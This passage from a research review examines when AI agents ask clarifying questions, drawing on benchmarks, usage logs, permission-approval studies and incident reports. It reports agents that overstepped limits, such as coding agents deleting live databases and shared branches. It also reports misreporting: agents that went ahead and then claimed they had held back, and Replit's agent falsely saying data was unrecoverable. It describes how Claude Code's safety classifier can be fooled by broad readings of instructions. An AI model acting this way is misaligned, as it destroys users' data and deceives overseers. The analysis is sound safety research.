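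*Dude, Where's My State?* (2026) reports similar behaviour when agents lose information partway through a task. In some runs, Claude models pointed out that an input was missing and then continued with an invalid substitute.

Even an agent that stops may not tell the user why. Across all the AgentAbstain tasks on which agents should have stopped, the runs divided as follows:

| What the agent did | Share of runs |
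|---|---|
| Held back and said so | 59.9% |
| Held back without clearly saying so | 17.8% |
| Went ahead | 19.7% |
| Went ahead, then said it had held back | 2.6% |

The last group is small but the most dangerous, because the user has no reason to check for damage. A related mistake is to act before finding the problem. In one task, seven models would have left a traveller without a ticket because they cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other.

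These results seem to conflict with those in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, where most research agents showed no sign of noticing what was missing. The research agents may have missed the gaps because nothing drew attention to them, whereas Su and Cardie told the models to look for ambiguity and the tools in AgentAbstain displayed the reason to stop. A developer could therefore have an agent check for missing information before each irreversible step, but if it judges as poorly as GPT-4.1 did, about a third of its questions will be unnecessary.

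### How the harness affects asking

The same model can ask far more often in one harness than in another. In UnderSpecBench, Codex-5.1-mini asked in 31.8% of runs in Codex and 10.5% in OpenCode, an open harness that works with many companies' models. In OpenCode, it more often ended with a plan or a trial run that changed nothing. Haiku 4.5 differed much less, asking in 44.5% of runs in Claude Code and 38.3% in OpenCode.

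Ji and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from having a dedicated tool for asking the user, since the tool already presents asking as an option. They didn't test this by adding or removing the tool. The harnesses also differ in other ways, such as their standing instructions, and those differences could have the same effect.

Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, but it overstepped about as often, in 32.6% of runs compared with 32.2%. Its rate of safe success was lower in Codex, at 15.5% compared with 25.3%. The extra questions replaced correct actions and silent stops rather than wrong actions. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Codex, because a question ended the run, and some of those runs might have become safe successes if a user had replied. Still, a developer who counts only questions could easily mistake the increase for an improvement in safety.

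AM-BENCH shows a similar spread. Across the altered tasks, agents asked in an average of 26.6% of runs in NullClaw and between 8.5% and 10.7% in the other three harnesses. Among those three, the choice of model made more difference than the choice of harness. The effect of a harness also depended on the model. Switching from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised the share of runs in which DeepSeek V4 Pro asked from 3.0% to 47.3%, but lowered it for GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.4% to 10.5%.

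## Tests of which questions help and when to ask them

An answer helps an agent only if the agent does better with it than it would have without it. Researchers measure this by giving agents incomplete instructions and letting them question a *simulated user*, a language model that has the full instructions. They then compare the results with those of agents that can't ask.

On the coding test from the previous section, talking to a simulated user improved agents' results by up to 74% compared with working alone. But the agents struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones, and so to judge when to ask.

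### Which gaps are worth a question

Pu and colleagues used LHAW to make 285 incomplete tasks. Of these, 100 involve finding information with outside tools (from a benchmark called MCP-Atlas), 100 are code repairs (SWE-Bench Pro) and 85 are office jobs in a simulated company (TheAgentCompany). They ran agents on each task several times without letting them ask, and sorted the gaps by what happened:

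- **Outcome-critical:** Every attempt failed.
- **Divergent:** At least one attempt succeeded, but the attempts ended differently.
- **Benign:** Every attempt succeeded, so the agents could reliably work out what was missing.

They discarded a task if removing a detail turned it into a different but complete task. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 becomes a request for all users without the age range, so an agent has no reason to ask.

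Claude Opus 4.5's results on MCP-Atlas show how much the type of gap matters. A task counts as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded:

| Type of gap | Tasks | Solved without asking | Solved when able to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-critical | 50 | 14% | 70% |
| Divergent | 30 | 73% | 77% |
| Benign | 20 | 90% | 100% |

Opus solved all 100 tasks when the instructions were complete. Most of its gain from asking came from the outcome-critical gaps, but even there the answers didn't fully make up for the missing information. GPT-5.2 solved 85% of benign tasks when it could ask, down from 95%, but the difference is only two tasks.

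Answers helped much less on the other benchmarks than on MCP-Atlas. Being able to ask raised the average success rate across models from 44% to 73% on MCP-Atlas, from 30% to 37% on the office tasks and from 73% to 79% on the code repairs.

### Asking too much and too little

On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 percentage points from asking questions. But GPT-5.2 asked in 97% of its runs, compared with 73% for Sonnet, and asked more questions per run. It therefore gained about 7 points per 100 questions, while Sonnet gained 17.

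On the code repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of runs, which raised its success rate from 69% to 91%. Sonnet asked in 11% of runs and its success rate did not improve, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked. These rates of asking are probably higher than in ordinary use, because Pu and colleagues told the agents that the task might lack critical information and that they should use the question tool to get it.

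Developers need to know how much the next question would add. Gain per question is a poor target because a model can score well on it by asking one excellent question and guessing everything else. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question on the office tasks, but it asked in only 18% of runs, and its total gain was smaller than GPT-5.2's.

Another experiment by Pu and colleagues allows a rough estimate. They gave Sonnet different descriptions of the user and counted its questions over 300 runs on MCP-Atlas. The score is the average share of each task's checks that the agent passed.

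| What Sonnet knew about the user | Questions | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Sitting with the agent, waiting for questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

When Sonnet was told the user was very busy, its gain of 16.7 points over 300 runs amounted to about 50 more completed tasks, or one for every 2.5 questions. Going from 186 questions to 266 added only 2.3 points, or one task for every 12 questions. If a question takes $1 worth of the user's attention, the questions Sonnet asked the busy user were worthwhile if a task was worth more than $2.50, while the last 80 were worthwhile only if a task was worth about $12. Compared with telling Sonnet nothing, telling it the user was very busy led it to ask 62 fewer questions but reduced its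 gain by 6.6 points, or about one task lost for every three questions saved. This is only one model, and a difference of two points could be chance, but the pattern suggests that a developer loses little by not encouraging extra questions and much more by discouraging them.

Pu and colleagues also had a language model look for faults in the agents' questions. The most common was bundling several questions into one, though a user might prefer that to several interruptions. Asking too little seems more serious, since the model found it in 26% of all runs with a question and in 48% of those that failed.

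### How the value of an answer falls over time

Gulati and colleagues took 84 incomplete tasks from the same collection and varied when the agent received the missing information. The agents couldn't ask for it, but a message from the user arrived partway through, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format". It came after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the steps that the same model needed with complete instructions. In other runs, the agent had the information from the start or never got it. They did more than 6,000 runs with four models.

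The researchers expected late answers to be worth less because the agent would already have done work that depended on the missing information. They express this as a limit:

VOI(t) ≤ VOI(0) × (1 − C(t))

VOI(0) is the value of having the missing information from the start, and VOI(t) is the value of getting it at time t. C(t) is the share of the work so far that is committed, meaning it depended on the missing information. Suppose complete instructions would raise the chance of success by 40 points. Once 75% of the work is committed, the answer can add at most 10 points.

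The limit assumes that the agent can't undo committed work, which is true of buying a non-refundable ticket but often false of writing a document or code. Gulati and colleagues also didn't measure C directly, so their results show how the value of an answer changes but don't test the formula.

These are the success rates on the two benchmarks where timing made a visible difference, again counting the best of three attempts. The number in brackets is how many task-model combinations each column covers.

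| When the information arrived | MCP-Atlas, goal (18) | MCP-Atlas, input (28) | SWE-Bench Pro, goal (21) | SWE-Bench Pro, input (24) | SWE-Bench Pro, constraint (31) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the start | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| At 10% | 0.78 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
| At 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.92 | 0.74 |
| At 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| At 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
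| At 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.56 |

On MCP-Atlas, learning the goal 10% of the way through a run was almost as good as knowing it from the start. At 30%, about three quarters of that benefit was gone, and by 70% all of it was. One task asked for data in a format suitable for a spreadsheet, and the models chose JSON, which is meant mainly for programs. When the correction came halfway through, two of the three models had to discard three to five steps, but when it came at 90%, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

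Gulati and colleagues conclude that input information keeps some value until about halfway. The evidence on MCP-Atlas is weak, since the difference between 0.36 and 0.33 is about one combination out of 28. The drop for goals between the 10% and 30% marks is larger, but it is still only five combinations out of 18.

According to the paper's abstract, any answer that arrives after the midpoint of a run leaves the agent worse off than no answer. The paper's results for code repair contradict this. Supplying a missing constraint 90% of the way through the run still gave a success rate of 0.68, compared with 0.56 without it, and late information about goals and inputs also helped. This may be because code is easy to revise. Only the results for inputs on MCP-Atlas clearly fit the claim.

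The result for constraints also needs care, because most of them were requirements that an agent can still meet near the end, such as a date range or a unit of measurement. The result may not apply to bans. If an agent learns about a spending limit after buying a ticket, or learns that a file is private after reading it, it can't undo the action by editing its report.

Gulati and colleagues also ran 300 sessions in which agents could choose when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The researchers consider this too late for questions about goals. But asking sooner might not have helped, because these sessions used the office tasks, where agents rarely succeeded even with complete instructions and learning the goal early made no difference.

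The experiment also doesn't show that an agent should ask everything at the start. The message always contained exactly what was missing, so the agent never wasted a question on something it could have looked up. For the Boston flight, it makes sense to ask which day the user wants to travel before searching, but to check the calendar before asking where the meeting is.

### Which questions users can answer

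A well-timed question is useless if the user doesn't know the answer. *Asking What Matters* (Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig, 2026) studied this with bug reports. GPT-5 rewrote 500 reports into versions that each lacked some kinds of information, and a coding agent then received 700 of these versions. It fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when it had the complete reports.

To find out which information mattered most, they trained a statistical model to predict success from what each report contained and calculated how much each kind of information contributed to the prediction, averaged over the possible combinations. Descriptions of the error, such as an error message, contributed most (0.183), followed by details of how to make the fix (0.098). Descriptions of the program's intended behavior contributed 0.057. The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide.

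Vijayvargiya and colleagues also argue that people often leave out the less valuable information. This claim is doubtful because they give conflicting figures for how often reports lack a description of the error, 65% in a table and 33% in the text.

They counted a question as answerable if the complete report contained the answer. Answerable questions tended to be about things the user could see, copy or do, such as an error message or the Python version. Unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal workings, such as the order in which its components run. The complete report is an imperfect guide to what its author knows, because people don't write down everything they know.

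The researchers then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask answerable questions about the most useful information and to avoid repeating itself or asking what the report already said. It asked all its questions before the coding agent started work. These are the results on 250 incomplete reports:

| Who asked the questions | Faults fixed | Questions per report | Answerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 22.4% | 0 | – |
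| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 | 34% |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 | 37% |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 | 37% |
| Nobody, with the complete report | 41.6% | 0 | – |

CLARITI did about as well as GPT-5 with 41% fewer questions. It asked about the error in 26% of its questions, compared with 10% for GPT-5. But nearly two thirds of each model's questions were for something the user had already said or probably couldn't provide. A real user would have had to read and reply to those too.

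When the researchers removed the reward for answerable questions, the agent fixed only 24.4% of the faults. They attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. But the share of answerable questions fell only from 37% to 34%, which seems too little to explain such a large drop.

### Rewarding useful questions and penalising needless ones

A model trained only to ask when something is missing could learn to ask every time. HiL-Bench, a test by Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026), therefore penalises both unnecessary questions and failures to ask for help, according to Gulati and colleagues. Always asking can be worse than never asking. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026), an untrained model scored 0.177 on questions about company accounts when it had to ask before every answer, and 0.312 when it answered directly.

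Their training method, CIGAsk, rewards a question according to how much the reply helps:

1. The model receives a question such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" and a table that covers both 2018 and 2019. It can ask up to three questions before answering. GPT-4o plays the user and knows which year they mean.
2. A program scores the final answer by how closely its words match the correct one.
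3. For each question the model asked, a frozen copy of the model estimates how likely the correct answer is, once with the user's reply in the conversation and once without it. The reward is 0.3 × (log P(correct answer with the reply) − log P(correct answer without it)), with limits on very large and very small values.
4. The model gets a bonus or penalty for whether it asked at all.
5. Training compares several attempts at the same task and makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the better ones.

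If the reply "2019" raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 60%, the reward in the third step is 0.3 × log 3, or about 0.33. If the model asks "Could you provide more context?" and the user only repeats the original question, the probability hardly changes and the reward is close to zero.

The copy has to stay frozen because the model would otherwise grade its own questions by a standard that shifts during training. When Li and colleagues used the model being trained as the judge, the final score fell from 0.795 to 0.607.

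The bonus or penalty in the fourth step depends on whether the original question was ambiguous:

| | Model asks | Model doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous question | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Clear question | −0.3 | 0 |

Li and colleagues trained versions of the model without one or both of these rewards to see what each contributed:

| Rewards used in training | Answer score | Asked when ambiguous | Asked when clear |
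|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.795 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| Only the bonus or penalty | 0.744 | 76.3% | 16.7% |
| Only the reward for useful replies | 0.736 | 17.1% | 3.6% |
| Neither | 0.683 | 8.7% | 3.5% |

The model learned when to ask mainly from the bonus and penalty. The reward for useful replies improved its questions but couldn't teach it to start asking, because a model that asks no questions never receives that reward.

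Only about 16% of the questions in this dataset are ambiguous, so most of even the best version's requests for clarification would be unnecessary. Out of 100 questions, it would ask for clarification on about 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones. The same training led to far fewer unnecessary requests from another model, Gemma-2-9B, which would ask for clarification on about 13 of the ambiguous questions and fewer than three of the clear ones. Its answer score was only slightly lower, at 0.774.

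CIGAsk needs training data with known correct answers and labels that show which questions are ambiguous. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the labels by comparing outcomes. It runs the agent repeatedly from the same point in a conversation, making it ask a particular question first in some runs and letting it continue as normal in others. The question's value is the average difference in results between the two sets of runs. If the agent would have succeeded anyway, the question has no value, however much it revealed about the user.

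For example, an agent might have to choose between two flights run by the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the user needs to arrive helps the agent choose, while asking which airline they prefer only reveals something about the user.

A second, smaller model learns to predict these differences, and the agent asks a suggested question only if the predicted difference is positive. The predictions need regular updating, because a question may become less useful as the agent gets better at managing without it.

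CLEAT had the highest average score in all ten settings that Huang and colleagues tested, though several of its leads were within the normal variation between runs. Its clearest lead was on travel planning, where it scored 63.7% and the next best method scored 50.5%. Rewarding the same model for reducing its uncertainty about the user's goal gave 43.8%. This supports the argument from decision theory that a question is worth asking for its effect on the decision, not for how much it reveals. But CLEAT has to replay the same conversation several times from the same point, which a developer can do with a simulated user but not with a real one.

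### Getting better questions without retraining

Developers who can't retrain a model can change the software around it. In *Ask or Assume?*, Edwards and Schuster (2026) had one agent look for missing information while another wrote the code. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this multi-agent system solved 69.4% of coding tasks with incomplete instructions, compared with 61.2% for a single agent. The multi-agent system asked few questions on simple tasks and more on complex ones.

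The gain may come from having one agent only look for gaps, since an agent that is writing code can usually keep going without the missing detail. But *CONTRA* (2026), which proposes a competing method, reports that the two-agent design often fails to ask necessary questions. In tests with four coding agents, each allowed up to five questions, CONTRA did better at asking necessary questions while avoiding needless ones.

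Changing only the prompt takes less work. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) has the agent rate, at each step, how confident it is in its next action and how incomplete it thinks the request is. The agent asks the user only when the second rating passes a threshold. A single confidence score can't show whether the agent is unsure because a shop sells many similar shirts, in which case it should look more carefully, or because the user never gave a size, in which case it should ask.

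Matsnev tested this on simulated household tasks, half of them incomplete. The measure combined how many incomplete tasks the agent asked about with how many of its questions were necessary. Averaged over five models, this measure was 73% higher than with a single confidence score. The method relies on the model's own estimate of what is missing, so it can't help with a gap the model doesn't notice.

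### What simulated users leave out

Nearly all of these results depend on simulated users, which are unusually good at answering questions. Pu and colleagues gave their simulated user the complete task and a list of the missing details, and told it to supply the exact values. It replies immediately, and its tenth answer is as careful as its first. A person might be irritated by the tenth question and type "just do it". Pu and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure the burden on the user, so their results show what questions can achieve but not whether people would put up with them.

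Some evidence suggests that people like being asked. In the user studies reported in *Curiosity by Design* (2025), participants strongly preferred a coding assistant that asked clarifying questions over ordinary assistants. But people who have set aside time to try out an assistant may be more patient with questions than people it interrupts during a meeting.

These tests also leave out delay, since the agent gets an answer to its question before its next step. A real user may reply an hour later, after the fare has gone up. The agent might do better to carry on with other work or make a reversible guess, but a test with instant replies gives it no reason to learn this.

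Wrong answers can also affect what a model learns. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with a much smaller model as the simulated user during training. In a check of eight cases, only one of the smaller model's replies matched what the user was supposed to mean. For example, when the agent asked which period the user meant, the simulated user gave a whole year instead of the change between two quarters. The agent trained with it asked about only 46% of the ambiguous questions, down from 87%, and its answer score fell from 0.795 to 0.677. Training an agent on careless replies from real users might likewise teach it to ask less often.

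Real users may be more helpful than simulated ones in some ways. Li and colleagues told their simulated user to answer only what the agent asked and to keep each reply under 20 words. A real traveller asked about departure times might reply, "Monday evening, and I'll have a big suitcase," which fills two gaps after one question.

People also change their minds. *Fewer Clarifications, Better Code* (2026), a test of coding assistants, forbids its simulated user to contradict or withdraw anything it has already said. A real traveller might ask for Monday evening, see that the fare is $200 higher, and decide to fly on Tuesday morning. An agent that checks again before paying would catch this, but its second question would look unnecessary in a test where the first answer is always final.

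## Questions, approvals and accidents in deployed agents

Most evidence about real users comes from usage logs and accident reports. Researchers can use logs to count how often agents ask questions and how often people correct them, but can seldom tell why. Accident reports explain single cases in detail but don't show how common such cases are, and neither source includes wrong guesses that users never notice.

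### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) studied how people use Claude Code. It sampled 500,000 completed turns, a turn being the work the agent does between one message from the user and the next. These were the most common reasons for the agent to stop:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
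| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Only 13% of these stops were plainly about an incomplete request. The share rises to 48% if choices between approaches also count as gaps, though some of those choices may have concerned technical details that the user would happily have left to the agent. Requests for approval are a separate category.

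People's reasons for interrupting the agent also suggest gaps in its instructions. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 5% they changed the requirements. The agent might have prevented some of the interruptions for context or corrections by asking a question at the right time.

Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The blog post *Claude Code Auto Mode* misreports this as Claude stopping to ask twice as often as people interrupt it. The study did find that Claude asked more often than people interrupted, but the factor of two compares complex tasks with simple ones. The higher rate on complex tasks is weak evidence of good judgment, because those tasks contain more decisions, and an agent could ask more often without being any better at recognising which decisions need a question.

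Experienced users gave the agent more freedom than new users did, but also interrupted it more often. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among experienced users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

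That is plausible, but part of the change may have more mundane explanations. Someone who approves every action can stop the agent by rejecting one, which doesn't count as an interruption. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some people may have taken a while to find the setting that changes this. The people who stay for 750 sessions may also have been less cautious from the start.

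The study covers one company's products in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude itself classified the conversations, and for privacy reasons Anthropic's researchers couldn't read them to check its classifications. They also didn't measure whether Claude's questions were needed, and they warn that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask about things it could have settled alone.

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) independently collected logs from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their sessions. In almost 18,000 sessions, mostly with Claude Code, the agents rarely stopped to ask for clarification. Users interrupted in 4.5% of turns. In another 45.7%, they corrected the work, rejected it or reported that it had failed after the agent had finished.

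The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because an agent can ask questions more often than people interrupt it and still ask rarely. This would be true if it asked in 6% of turns and people interrupted in 5%. But comparing questions with interruptions makes the agent look better than it should, because users corrected agents afterwards about ten times as often as they stopped them midway.

### What users correct and what they never see

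*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined what such corrections were about. A language model searched 20,574 sessions, including 5,785 from an earlier version of Baumann and colleagues' collection, and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent had done.

In 27% of these episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted. An underspecified request caused 44% of those misreadings, or about 12% of all the episodes. For example, one developer asked for pagination, meaning separate pages with numbers to click, and the agent built a page that keeps loading as the reader scrolls.

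In a larger share of cases, 38%, an agent broke an explicit instruction. Those were not gaps, and asking more questions would not have prevented most of them. In another 10%, an agent went beyond what the developer had asked for, and some of those cases may have been constraint gaps. The language model's labels for causes matched the researchers' labels only 72% of the time, so the 12% is a rough figure.

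About 90% of the episodes made extra work for developers or reduced their trust, without irreversibly damaging a system. This fits Anthropic's study of nearly a million sampled actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, in which only 0.8% of the actions appeared to be irreversible. That is still about 8,000 actions, though some were as minor as emailing a customer.

Tang, Chen and colleagues could count only the problems developers objected to in the conversation, so they missed any that developers fixed without comment or never noticed. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some idea of how much opportunity agents have to fill gaps without saying so. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made around 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it, and Claude made the rest.

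Suppose a session involves 10 decisions about what to do and 40 about how to do it. At those rates, the agent makes 35 of the 50 itself. The user is probably glad not to be consulted about most of them, such as which file to open first. But a few may matter a lot, such as which company's database the project will depend on. The log doesn't record which of the 35 the user would have wanted to make. The developer who asked for pagination could see the mistake on the screen, but someone who has never compared databases wouldn't know whether to object to the agent's choice.

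### Why users approve nearly everything

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% in August 2026.

A high approval rate could mean that the agent nearly always proposes something sensible, or that people have stopped reading the requests. You can't tell which from the rate alone. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, ten of them dangerous. A user who rejects all ten, plus 20 safe ones as a matter of taste, approves 97%, and so does a user who rejects only one of the ten and 29 safe ones.

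Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests, and takes this as a sign that they read plans more carefully. They may well read them more carefully, but a plan also gives them more to object to. If each plan contained 16 separate decisions, and each had a 3% chance of drawing an objection, users would reject about 39% of plans even if they read each decision no more carefully than a permission request.

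A controlled test gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, so repeated requests seem to have made the testers less attentive.

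The testers had less to lose than a programmer working on their own project, so 13.6% may underestimate the rate in real use. Anthropic also had a reason to stress how badly people do, because it published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. But developers' descriptions of their own habits are consistent with the result. In a survey of 203 people who use coding agents, reported in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026), 64% said they often approved at least one type of action, such as connecting to outside services or reading sensitive files, without looking closely.

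Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote were only slightly less likely than others to often approve some type of action without close review (61% against 67%), and that difference could be chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents were more likely to approve actions this way than those who knew of none (70% against 43%), even after Wu and colleagues allowed for how much the developers used agents.

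Permission requests are therefore a poor way to catch an agent's wrong guesses. If users notice a dangerous command only one time in seven, they will probably notice a mistaken one even less often. Developers in the survey who inspected a line-by-line comparison of the old and new code were less likely to approve destructive commands or changes to live systems. They may just be more careful, but it is plausible that approval requests work better when they show what is about to change.

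### How people respond to questions

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers wanted an agent to pause when instructions were ambiguous, and 65% wanted it to pause before changing critical, live or security-sensitive code. Among developers who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, 66% wanted a pause for ambiguity, compared with 40% of the others.

People's stated preferences don't show how a question affects them. Psychologists and computer scientists were measuring the effects of interruptions long before language models. Piotr Adamczyk and Brian Bailey found in *If Not Now, When?* (2004) that an interruption's effect on people's mood depended on when it came during a task. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (2008), Gloria Mark and colleagues found that people who were interrupted finished their work faster and did it no worse, but reported more stress, frustration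 and effort. A developer who measures only how much work users get done could therefore miss this burden.

Neither experiment involved AI agents, but together they favour asking straight after the request, when the user is still attentive and hasn't started on something else. Timing experiments by Gulati and colleagues found that an answer about the goal also helps the agent most at that point.

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, tested questions asked at this point. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as choosing an apartment or planning a dinner for friends, and an AI assistant to help. Half got a recommendation immediately. The others first answered two multiple-choice questions about their preferences. Everyone saw three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task, such as a spending limit.

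| | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time spent reviewing a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

Only about 17% of those who answered questions agreed that doing so was extra effort. They were more satisfied with the assistant and less likely to ask for changes to suit their tastes, so the questions had probably helped it match their preferences. But they also checked the result less and let more mistakes through. People accepted 60% of flawed recommendations when the mistake was in a part of the decision that a question had covered, where the assistant had seemed most attentive, and 43% when it was elsewhere.

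The usual calculation of a question's value omits this effect because it assumes that the user will be just as likely to catch the remaining mistakes. If the rates in this experiment held generally, users would miss fewer faulty recommendations only if questions cut the share of faulty recommendations by more than a quarter, because 39% is three quarters of 52%.

Many good questions would meet that threshold. In the tests on MCP-Atlas, for instance, answers rescued more than half of the tasks that had a critical gap. A trivial question might not meet it, and could make the user wrongly think the agent had been thorough. However, the participants weren't spending their own money and might have checked a real lease more carefully.

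### Three accidents

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It ran into a problem with a login credential and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.

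Nobody had asked the agent to delete anything. To delete the volume, the agent searched for an access token (a key that lets a program use a service) and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know it could also delete data. The agent assumed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but the volume held the company's live data. Car rental firms had customers arriving the next morning and no record of their bookings.

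Whether this was a gap is partly open to interpretation. Ji and colleagues, who cite the accident as a reason for building their benchmark, treat it as a case of unstated scope. It does look like a constraint gap, because nobody had told the agent which credentials it could use. But the agent also had standing rules. One, as the agent later quoted it, forbade destructive commands in Git, a system for tracking versions of code, unless the user explicitly asked for them. Deleting a storage volume isn't a Git command, so the rule didn't strictly apply, though its purpose was clear enough. The agent also quoted a rule against guessing, which it plainly broke.

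Crane asked the agent for an explanation after the deletion and calls its response a confession, but a model can give convincing reasons for its actions even if those reasons didn't cause them. It is plausible that the agent made the assumption about staging, because that fits the task, but this is less certain than the deletion itself.

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was using Replit's agent, which builds apps from written requests, to make an app for SaaStr, a community for software founders. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted a live database even though Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes. His instructions therefore left no gap for the agent to fill. By SaaStr's account, the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. After the deletion, it falsely claimed that the data could not be recovered.

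In this case too, someone had left out information, but it was Replit, which hadn't told Lemkin's team that the app used a single database for both testing and real data. If they had known, they might not have let the agent work on it. A question from the agent wouldn't have given them this information, because they were the ones who lacked it.

The clearest example of a gap comes from Anthropic's log of mistakes by agents inside the company. An employee asked for help to "clean up old branches" without saying whether this meant the copies on their own computer or the shared ones on the server. The agent listed the shared branches, picked those whose names fitted a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. In a similar case, someone wrote "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the running job with the most similar name, although it could have been a colleague's.

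The three accidents differ in what would have prevented the loss:

| Accident | A question | Narrower permissions | A backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Probably, if it made clear what the volume held | Yes, a token that could only manage web addresses | Limited the loss, but not the disruption |
| Replit | No, the user had already forbidden changes | Yes, access to a separate test database only | Limited the loss |
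| Old branches | Yes, "Only the copies on your computer?" | Yes, no right to delete shared branches | Yes, if someone still had a copy |

Asking first would have been a less reliable safeguard at PocketOS than it seems. An agent that believed the volume belonged to staging might have asked, "Shall I delete the staging volume?" and passed its mistake on to Crane. Crane might have stopped to check, since nobody had planned to delete anything. But testers in Anthropic's experiment approved dangerous commands, which suggests that it would have been unwise to rely on Crane catching the mistake.

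Narrower permissions would have worked in all three cases, whether the agent was filling a gap or disobeying an order. But someone has to set them up in advance, and Crane and Railway disagree about whether that was possible. Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Mahmoud Abdelwahab, replying for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, said that narrower tokens existed but conceded that the company hadn't made it obvious which one to choose. Each side had an interest in blaming the other. Both agree that Railway's system carried out the agent's command immediately, while a person who deleted the same volume through the website would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

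Railway has since added the same delay for commands sent by programs, and Replit has separated its test databases from live ones. Both changes limit the damage from a wrong guess but don't make the agent less likely to guess wrong.

Backups were of limited help. Railway kept the volume's ordinary backups where the same command could delete them, and more than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane had only a three-month-old copy. Railway later recovered all the data from its own systems, but Crane had already spent a day helping customers rebuild their bookings from payment records and emails. At Replit, the agent's false claim nearly kept SaaStr from trying a recovery that worked.

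### Checks that don't depend on the user

A developer can have another model check an agent's actions if people don't read permission requests and can't foresee every permission the agent might misuse. Claude Code's *auto mode* does this. It lets routine actions, such as reading files, go ahead. A classifier checks riskier actions, together with what the user has written, and blocks any that seem dangerous and that the user hasn't authorised. The agent then has to find a safer way or ask the user.

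Anthropic designed the classifier to treat anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. "Clean up my branches" therefore doesn't permit the agent to delete a batch of them. Anthropic also withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that the agent can't use them to get an action approved.

In an early evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked about 40 of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees (0.4%). It let through about nine of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped (17%). Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had detected the danger but had interpreted something the user said too broadly. For example, it took "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite the project's history. Like the agent, the classifier had to interpret an incomplete instruction,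 and it sometimes made the same mistake.

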